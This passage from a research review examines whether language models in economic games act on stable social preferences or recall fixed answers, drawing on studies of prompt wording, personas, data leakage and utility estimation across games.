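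The results with neutral wording also have a weakness. In each version, the list of rules began with the action that costs both players one dollar, which was X in the standard version and Y in the flipped one. A model that picked the first action in the list would have appeared to adapt perfectly. Shuffling the order of the rules would show whether models were doing this.

### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

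Ong's neutral prompt removed the prisoners, the prison years and the two action words together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed their prompt in steps. Four open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, answering without written reasoning. The original prompt included the game's name and a hint that mutual defection is its equilibrium. They removed the hint, then the name, then doubled all the payoffs and added 1, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the first player's cooperation rate in percent.

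| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hint removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Name also removed | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Action words also replaced | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the action was called "cooperate", but only about half the time when it was called Circle or Square. Doubling the payoffs and adding 1 doesn't change the incentives of selfish or altruistic players, so the steady rates in the fourth row fit both preferences and fixed answers. The drop in the last row is more informative because renaming an action doesn't change any outcome.

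Llama 3 8B cooperated 3 percent of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and 51 percent when the researchers removed the name, though rates then varied widely between runs. It was the only model that looked selfish with the name included, apparently because it had learned that players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models had apparently learned to choose "Cooperate".

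With neutral labels, payoffs seemed to affect some choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs, six of them social dilemmas. Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in at most 1 percent of its moves in each of the six, though it had cooperated 47 percent of the time in the disguised textbook game. The researchers assigned the labels Circle and Square at random, so a habit of choosing one label can't explain this. Qwen's play was close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of the 48 games, mostly the easy ones in which a player has one best action whatever the other does. Llama 3 70B's play wasn't close in any. Qwen2.5 72B therefore appears to use payoffs when the calculation is simple and the words don't suggest an answer.

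The researchers also looked inside Llama 3 8B with the *logit lens*, a technique that shows which answer a network favours after each layer. Under all four prompts that contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the probability of cooperating climbed above 90 percent near the last layers, then fell below 40 percent at the end. This late rise did not appear with neutral labels. In six of the random games, the probability curves took one of two shapes, depending on which label the prompt listed first and not on the payoffs. The final answer mostly repeated the action that filled the history of play. The payoffs had little visible effect on the answer in these measurements, which cover only one small model from 2024 and artificial histories in which each player had made the same move every time.

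When the larger models reasoned in writing before answering, they came much closer to the selfish solution of the named game. Llama 3 70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. But that prompt contained the hint about mutual defection, and the researchers removed the hint only for models that answered at once, so the models that reasoned first may have either calculated the best move or copied it from the hint.

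### Roles and visible payoffs

If a prompt never states the payoffs, a model has to rely on the story. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) compared games with and without a visible payoff table. Four copies of a model acted as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In some runs the prompt also described each role's motives, while in the others it kept the role's title and told the agent only to act strategically.

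The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the Green Transition, in which all four players protect the environment, was an equilibrium, so no player could gain by changing only their own action. In the other 12, the equilibrium was the Tragedy of the Commons, in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody regulates, campaigns or buys green products. Each model played every scenario five times in each condition.

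In the 12 tragedy scenarios, runs almost never reached the payoff-driven equilibrium when the agents had personas or couldn't see the payoffs. The next table shows the percentage of runs without personas that reached the equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs visible | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 52.7 | 65 |
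| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.1 | 16.6 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 93.2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0 | 50.2 | 0 |

Both Qwen models reached the tragedy outcome once they could see the payoffs and had no persona. Llama hardly changed in any condition. Mistral left the green outcome in half the green scenarios but never reached the equilibrium in the others.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report which equilibrium the Qwen models reached when they reached one. With personas or hidden payoffs, over 99 percent of these equilibria were green. With visible payoffs and no personas, the tragedy share rose to 39.6 percent for the 7B model and 88.6 percent for the 32B model. These shares seem inconsistent with the rates in the table, which would give about 27 and 61 percent if every equilibrium were either green or tragedy, but the tragedy share rises in both sets of figures.

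The researchers conclude that personas suppress attention to payoffs. This fits the results in the tragedy scenarios but poorly explains those in the green scenarios, where Qwen2.5 32B reached the equilibrium in only 16.6 percent of runs even though the visible payoffs also supported it. A model that used the payoff table should have done at least as well as one that had to guess from the story, unless its agents expected each other to make mistakes. The table and the instruction to act strategically may instead have together prompted a different fixed answer, that strategic players look after themselves. The individual choices in the green scenarios would help decide between these explanations.

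The measure also doesn't show how often each agent makes the payoff-driven choice, because a run counts only if all four agents choose the right action. If each agent independently made that choice half the time, only 6 percent of runs would reach the tragedy outcome. The zero rates for Llama and Mistral could result from all four agents ignoring the payoffs or from a single activist always campaigning.

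An agent that follows a persona may also be acting on a preference rather than giving a fixed answer. A prompt that describes an activist's motives gives the agent something to value besides the listed payoffs, so it may campaign at a loss because of that assigned preference. But such a preference would have to persist when the prompt is reworded. When the researchers tried seven versions of the personas, the average scenario produced more than two different outcomes. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a persona reversed as the penalties grew.

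### The data-leakage argument

Even a model that responds correctly to a payoff table may be repeating training text about people in the same situation. This argument comes from a dispute over *social conventions*, which are shared habits such as using one name for a thing. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), paired model agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Whole populations came to use the same name, although the agents only interacted in pairs.

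Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the setup. They showed 14 models the rules and asked which theory these resembled, what to do after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that one should repeat a successful choice, though fewer predicted where the population would end up. An agent that works out a convention would therefore produce the same data as one that recalls how such games go. They argue that disguising the game with odd symbols is unlikely to help, since its structure remains recognisable.

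In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that recognising a game doesn't prove that the model plays it from memory. The names in their game are interchangeable, so an agent couldn't have learned from a textbook which one would become the convention. A small group of agents committed to another name could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the others were just repeating the known best move.

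This defence works much less well for the games economists usually give to models. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game because most classic games have either a known best strategy or a well-documented human result. In a footnote, they report informal tests with the ultimatum game in which most models, when asked, cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. A model's account of its own choice is weak evidence either way, but the researchers' reason for avoiding classic games applies to most of the experiments on fairness and cooperation.

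### Which payoff changes could settle it

Whether recall and preferences predict the same choices depends on what the model is assumed to have memorised. If it has memorised one answer per game, its choices should stay the same when the payoffs within that game change. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 gradually cooperated less as the payoffs changed, which is evidence against this kind of recall. Choices that stay the same under higher stakes are not evidence against it, because they fit both explanations.

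A model could also have memorised a rule that mentions payoffs or the length of the game, such as "defect when the game will end soon". Researchers then need a table for which the familiar answer is wrong. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) contains a good example, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie earns 2 points, a win with paper or scissors earns 3, and a win with rock earns 4. The winner's points and the loser's always add up to 4. Anyone who recalls the usual game will play each action a third of the time. Anyone attracted by the largest number will favour rock. In equilibrium, though, players choose paper half the time and the others a quarter each, because the larger prize for rock makes it worth guarding against. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, every action earns the same average:

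Rock: ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2

Paper: ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 2

Scissors: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2

If a model played paper half the time in this version and a third of the time in the ordinary one, its choices would be hard to explain as recall of the standard answer.

The hardest case to test is a model that has learned how people respond to payoffs. Its training text includes reports that people contribute more when contributions bring a higher return, and give more when giving costs less. A model that reproduced these patterns would respond to a new exchange rate in the right direction and by a realistic amount, so familiar kinds of payoff change would not distinguish it from a model acting on preferences.

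GARP can rule out one version of this, in which the model imitates a different person on each call. Its combined answers would then usually be inconsistent, as they were when Andreoni and Miller assembled artificial choosers from different students' answers. If the model always imitated the same typical person, its answers could satisfy GARP, and they would then follow one stable ranking of outcomes. Play that follows such a ranking is driven by preferences, even if the ranking came from the training text. Barrie and Törnberg note that research findings affect people too, citing evidence that economics students reach equilibrium outcomes more often than others. Changing the payoffs can test whether a player has a preference, but not where it came from.

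### The case for strategic reasoning

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, doubt that memory explains how models play. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of them, models from OpenAI and Google played against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The payoffs were always 5, 3, 1 and 0, but they varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

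The next table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated, in percent.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25 percent | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75 percent | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini's cooperation collapses in the last row, where the chance of another round is 25 percent, compared with 90 and 75 percent in the first two. With these payoffs, a grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 50 percent. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and disappeared from the population.

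Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings, random opponents and matches between models create situations the literature doesn't cover. They add that companies train their models on much the same literature, so models relying on recall should play alike. The models also explained nearly 32,000 moves in writing, often mentioning the time left and the opponent's likely strategy.

Gemini's change is good evidence against a single fixed answer of "cooperate" or "defect", but weaker evidence against a remembered rule. Introductions to the repeated game explain that people should defect when the future matters little, and the prompt stated the chance of ending. The difference between companies doesn't rule out fixed answers either, since later training could have given each model its own. GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7 percent cooperation may not be a reaction to the shorter game. When matches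 end so quickly, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so a model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will cooperate more often. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

The written explanations matter only if they influence the moves. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested this in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which played 250 games against five fixed strategies without being told the game's name. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to cooperate or defect. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the probability of the most profitable move rose from 27 percent before any reasoning to 83 percent after the full reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, it fell from 71 to 35 percent, often because the model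 abandoned a correct guess about its opponent.

The reasoning therefore affected the choice, sometimes improving it and sometimes making it worse. It usually covered the history, then the opponent's likely strategy, then the expected payoffs, and the model rarely settled on a move until the end. We would expect this if the payoffs entered the decision. But because the payoff table was the same in all 250 games, a model that had learned to defect against anyone who always cooperates could have written out the same sums and made the same moves.

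## Do preferences estimated in one setting predict choices in another?

A researcher can check whether a model's choices satisfy GARP without knowing the preference ranking behind them or predicting its next choice. Prediction is harder because she has to estimate the ranking from one set of choices, then use it to forecast choices when the payoffs, the game or the game's description changes.

Fixed answers can be consistent within one game and still fail to predict choices in another. Suppose a model cooperates in Pal and colleagues' game at every x up to 8. If simple altruism is the reason, the model gives the other player's points at least 0.8 times the weight of its own. In a dictator game where each point given up brings the recipient two, a player with that weight should give everything away. A model that has learned "cooperate" for the first game and "split equally" for the second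 will give away half. Its choices are consistent within each game, but the forecast is off by half the budget. Similarly, the utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo described its choices well under one wording of the prices but would have predicted them badly under the other.

A correct forecast doesn't prove that a model has preferences either, because a selfish utility function will also predict the choices of a model that has only learned to choose selfishly in every game.

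### Envy and guilt in the ultimatum game

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, made an early attempt to estimate such functions. They ran 56 versions of the ultimatum game, with 100 replies to each, and analysed the six models out of nine that could reliably work out both players' earnings. They used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed for people:

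U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

The envy parameter α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and the guilt parameter β measures how much she dislikes having more.

A responder's refusals reveal α. If she accepts a share s below one half, she gets s but ends up 1 − 2s behind, so she accepts when s is at least α(1 − 2s). Someone who starts accepting at 20 percent has an α of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, and someone who starts at 30 percent has an α of 0.75. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which gave it an extremely large α, but a model with the fixed answer "reject" would refuse the same offers.

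Guilt is harder to estimate from offers. Offering one more dollar costs the proposer a dollar but shrinks her lead by two, which is worth 2β to her. She should therefore offer an equal split if β is above one half, and the least the responder will accept if it is below. Guilt alone can't explain an offer of 40 percent. The proposer must also fear rejection, so any estimate of β from her offers depends on what she expects the responder to accept.

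Ross and colleagues estimated more guilt and less envy in the models than in people, meaning that the models accepted lower offers. They also measured how much offers varied within one pool of money and across pools of different sizes. Sampling noise can explain variation within one pool, but it is a less natural explanation when the average share changes from pool to pool. Enlarging the pool multiplies every utility in the Fehr-Schmidt function by the same number, so the preferred share should stay the same. The researchers concluded that most models were not reliably consistent across settings.

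### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, went further by comparing estimates from direct choices with estimates from play. They used one utility function for everything. With simpler symbols, and leaving out a division that only sets the units, it is

U = m[(1 − w)X + wY] − q|X − Y| + vE

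X is the model's own payoff, Y is the other player's, and E is an environmental outcome that nobody receives as money. The altruism share w ranges from 0 for a player who ignores the other's payoff to 1 for one who ignores her own. A player who values the other's points at 0.4 times her own has a w of about 0.29. The weight q is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it, and v is the weight on E.

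The model may also make mistakes. The researchers combined the logit rule, under which better options are likelier, with a *lapse rate* ε, the chance that the model ignores the payoffs and picks at random. With n options, the probability of option j is

P(j) = (1 − ε) × exp(bUⱼ) / Σ exp(bUₖ) + ε/n

where the sum runs over all the options and b measures how closely the choices follow the utilities.

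To estimate the parameters, software tries many combinations of values. For each combination, it calculates the utility of every option, converts the utilities into probabilities, and multiplies together the probabilities of the choices the model made. Suppose one combination gives three observed choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives each choice 0.7. The products are 0.216 and 0.343, so the second combination fits the choices better. The software also accounts for starting assumptions, which here favour few mistakes, and returns a range of plausible values for each parameter.

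Different payoffs carry information about different parameters:

| Parameter | Payoff variation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Altruism (w) | The exchange rate between the two players' payoffs |
| Inequality (q) | Whether the chooser is ahead or behind |
| Environment (v) | Environmental gains at different costs, in choices that leave the gap between the players unchanged |
| Precision (b) | Small and large differences in utility, with repeated choices |
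| Lapse rate (ε) | Choices in which one option is far better than the rest |

To separate altruism from aversion to inequality, researchers need to observe a player's choices both when she is ahead and when she is behind. Suppose she has w = 0.3 and q/m = 0.1. When she is ahead, helping the other player also narrows the gap, so the weight on his payoff is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the weight on her own is 0.6. She gives if each point she loses brings him more than 1.5. When she is behind, helping him widens the gap, so the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and she gives only if each point she loses brings him more than 4. From these two switching points, a researcher can recover the weights on his payoff, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is w, and half their difference is q/m.

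Low precision and lapses both produce mistakes, but only lapses still do so when one option is far worse than the other. With two options and a lapse rate of 0.1, the model picks the worse option at least 5 percent of the time, however bad it is. Under the logit rule alone, that share approaches zero as the option gets worse. The overall size of the weights can't be estimated separately from precision, since doubling m, q and v while halving b leaves every probability the same. Abels and colleagues therefore required m, v and the absolute value of q to add up to 1.

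### The same models in direct choices and in games

The direct choices came from fifteen instruments, ten established and five new, with 220 menus in total. Some were dictator decisions and budget lines of the kind Andreoni and Miller used. In others, the model could keep tokens or use them to retire European emission permits.

The researchers also had the models play three games with a scripted partner. One was a public goods game. Another was a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose part of their remaining tokens if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. The third was a common-pool resource dilemma, in which the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds, with ten new tokens per round.

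The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to predict the partner's behaviour. The researchers created 500 scenarios per game, varying the returns, initial wealth, number of rounds and environmental effects. In some public goods games contributing harmed the environment, so the researchers could separate concern for the partner from concern for the environment. They repeated 100 scenarios ten times to measure how much the answers varied. For these games they also estimated how much the model discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, and whether it tended to repeat its last move.

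Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B all looked much more generous in the direct choices than in the games. When the models were not told what to value, their estimated altruism share was about one half in the direct choices, meaning they weighted the two players' payoffs about equally. In all three games it was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the direct choices and lower in the games. Inequality had little weight in either.

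This difference matters for prediction. Suppose each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to her partner. She gives up 0.4 for him to gain 0.8, an exchange rate of 2. Leaving the environment aside, a player with w = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, and one with w = 0 should contribute none.

Abels and colleagues tested the forecast on final rounds, when the models have no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more than the estimates from direct choices predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

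In the last round of a public goods game, the model knows the partner's rule, and its current move can't affect what the partner does. It therefore faces the same monetary choice as in a dictator game, which is how much to give up at a known exchange rate. Poor planning or doubts about the partner can't easily explain why the models were generous in the dictator game and selfish in the public goods game. A fixed answer for each type of task could explain it, such as "share" when the prompt asks for an allocation and "earn" when it describes a game.

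A player with stable preferences might also treat a passive recipient differently from a partner who earns his own tokens. The utility function omits that distinction and any wish to reward or punish the partner for earlier moves. The researchers could test the first possibility by giving the recipient in a dictator task the same income and history as the partner in the game. They used only one description of each game, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

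### Transfer between games

Estimates from one game predicted play in another much better, but the evidence comes mainly from models with assigned preferences. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings and one that cares about both equality and the environment. For the 23 with a defined target, intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the direct choices.

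These correlations depend heavily on the extreme personas. In the games, the average estimate of w was 0.05 when the target was 0 and 0.93 when it was 1, but intended material weights, m, of one third and one half produced nearly identical averages of 0.47 and 0.48. Some instructions also carried over poorly between games. The persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

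Within each game, the researchers fitted a statistical model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. Estimating both preferences and errors gave better predictions than assuming that the language model followed its instructions, even when they estimated its errors under that assumption. It also predicted better than estimating preferences while assuming almost no errors. The language model therefore departed from its instructions in a way that was partly systematic, enough to help predict its choices under new payoffs.

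The researchers then used all the parameters estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. Their benchmark was an ideal player who knew the persona's intended preferences and almost never made mistakes. The transferred estimates usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this benchmark. They were slightly less accurate in a few cases, including when the researchers used Muse's resource-game estimates to predict its contributions to the public good. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games.

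This is good evidence that a model can apply an assigned goal in more than one game. It is weaker evidence that the model has a preference of its own, because each persona's instructions were in the prompt for both games. Without a persona, estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games, but a fixed answer of "maximise your own earnings" would produce the same result.

### The same payoffs in forty descriptions

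Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, kept the game the same and changed its description. They wrote forty versions of each of seven one-shot tasks, mostly with ChatGPT. In the dictator game, for example, the money was a surprise performance bonus in one version and leftover project funds in another. They drew new payoffs at random and collected repeated answers, with and without written reasoning, from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1-nano.

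They fitted a linear regression, rather than a utility function, to predict the model's action from the payoffs. They trained one regression on a group of descriptions and another on a description outside that group, then used both to predict new answers under the outside description. If the wording doesn't affect how the model responds to payoffs, the two regressions should make nearly the same predictions.

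The main measure of discrepancy is the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1, between the two sets of predictions, each paired with the model's actual answers. The table gives the average distance for the four models and how it changed when they reasoned first. The number of possible answers follows from the payoff ranges.

| Task | Possible answers | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
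|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Two-player game with random payoffs | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.27 |
| Beauty contest | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Public goods game | 301 to 2,001 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| Dictator game | 251 to 2,001 | 0.53 | +0.01 |
| Trust game, first mover | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.53 | −0.04 |

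In the beauty contest, players try to guess a given fraction or multiple of the average guess. In this version of the trust game, the first mover chooses how much to invest.

Dong and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over worst in tasks that invite thoughts of fairness and cooperation, but the number of possible answers may explain part of this ranking. They sorted the predictions into up to twenty bins to calculate the distance between them. If almost every decision has a different answer, the distance is roughly the share of decisions for which the two predictions fall into different bins. With only two possible answers, many of these differences cancel out when the decisions are added up, which lowers the distance.

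The distance can therefore be large even when the predictions differ only a little. Suppose one regression predicts that a dictator will give away 50 percent and the other predicts 52.5 percent. If the sums are spread evenly from $250 to $2,000, the predictions differ by about $28 on average, but roughly 60 percent of them would fall into different bins.

The prediction errors suggest a much smaller problem. Training on other descriptions increased the typical error by only about 3 percent without written reasoning and 1 percent with it. The increase was largest in the ultimatum game, at about 3.6 percent, and smallest in the lottery task, at 0.3 percent. The distance depends heavily on the fitting method. When the researchers replaced the regression with a random forest, a more flexible method, the average distance rose from 0.35 to 0.61, but the increase in error stayed at about 2 percent.

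These small increases may understate the effect of wording. If a model's answers vary widely for reasons that the regression leaves out, both regressions predict badly, and a difference between them hardly changes the error. In a separate analysis, using the description as well as the payoffs explained another 7.6 percentage points of the variation in answers when models answered without reasoning, and 3.4 points when they reasoned. Wording clearly mattered, but these figures are not evidence that it usually outweighed the payoffs.

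Some descriptions could also matter to a player with stable preferences. She might keep more of a performance bonus than of leftover project funds because she feels entitled only to the bonus. This objection is weaker for the lottery task and the two-player game with random payoffs, where a change of business setting gives her less reason to change her choice.

### Stable rankings with unstable strength

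*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that a preference can keep its direction while its strength changes, in choices between investments that each have an expected return and a measure of risk. Twelve models had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B". For open models, the researchers could read the network's score for each answer before the software drew one at random. At temperature 1, the difference between two scores determines the odds of one answer over the other, just as a difference in utility does under the logit rule.

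The models preferred investments that had both a higher return and lower risk. They also ranked the options consistently and responded smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk. But moving an option to another position could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two.

For example, if option A's score is 3 points higher than B's, the model would choose A about 95 percent of the time. If a change of position lowers A's score by one point, the model would still choose A 88 percent of the time. If A starts only half a point ahead, the same change would lower its share from 62 to 38 percent. A utility function could therefore forecast clear choices well and close ones badly, even though the ranking is mostly stable.

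The researchers observed the scores directly, so random sampling can't explain these shifts. The presentation changed how the model evaluated the options. The study covers investments without another player, and single-token answers leave no room for reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for social preferences or for models that reason first.

### Noise, misreading or no stable preference

Poor transfer could mean that a model has no stable preference, or that it has one but noise or a misreading of the task hides it in some settings.

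Noise alone is a poor explanation for the gap between direct choices and games. Random mistakes pull contributions towards the middle of the range. They could make a generous player contribute less, but they wouldn't make her reliably earn a high payoff at her partner's expense, as Muse and Qwen did in the public goods game. Misunderstood rules are also an unlikely explanation, because earning so much takes some understanding of the payoffs. The persona results also count against these explanations, since the models could act selfishly or generously in both settings when prompted to.

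The models may instead have misread the purpose of the task. Without a stated goal, a model could assume that it should win a game but be fair when dividing money. Researchers could test this by stating the same neutral goal in both settings. If the estimates then agreed, the models would have been assuming different goals in the two settings. If the estimates still differed, it would be more plausible that the models have a separate fixed answer for each type of task.

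Written reasoning had mixed effects. In the two-player game with random payoffs, it reduced Dong and colleagues' measure of discrepancy by about 80 percent, which suggests that the models had struggled to extract the payoffs from the description when they answered at once. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, also had low discrepancies in the three tasks it completed, including 0.05 in this game. In the ultimatum game, however, reasoning made the four other models' behaviour carry over less well. If reasoning only uncovered preferences the models already had, it should have helped there too.

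Comparing three forecasts would separate the explanations more directly. The first would use the same preferences and error rates in both settings, the second would use the same preferences but separate error rates, and the third would estimate both separately for each setting. If the second forecast predicted new choices as well as the third, a stable preference with varying noise would explain the data. If the third predicted them better, the case for one stable ranking would be weak. Abels and colleagues transferred preferences and error parameters together, so their results don't separate the two. They also warn that joint estimation can't guarantee a unique division between preferences and mistakes.

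Researchers should first test the method on agents whose preferences they know, such as those that Lu and colleagues trained on explicit utility functions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a check of this kind. The researchers trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. To run a similar check for social preferences, researchers could fit the utility function to a trained agent's choices in the dictator game, then use it to forecast the agent's contributions to a public good. If that forecast failed even though the agent followed its assigned preferences in both tasks, a failed forecast for an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it lacks preferences.
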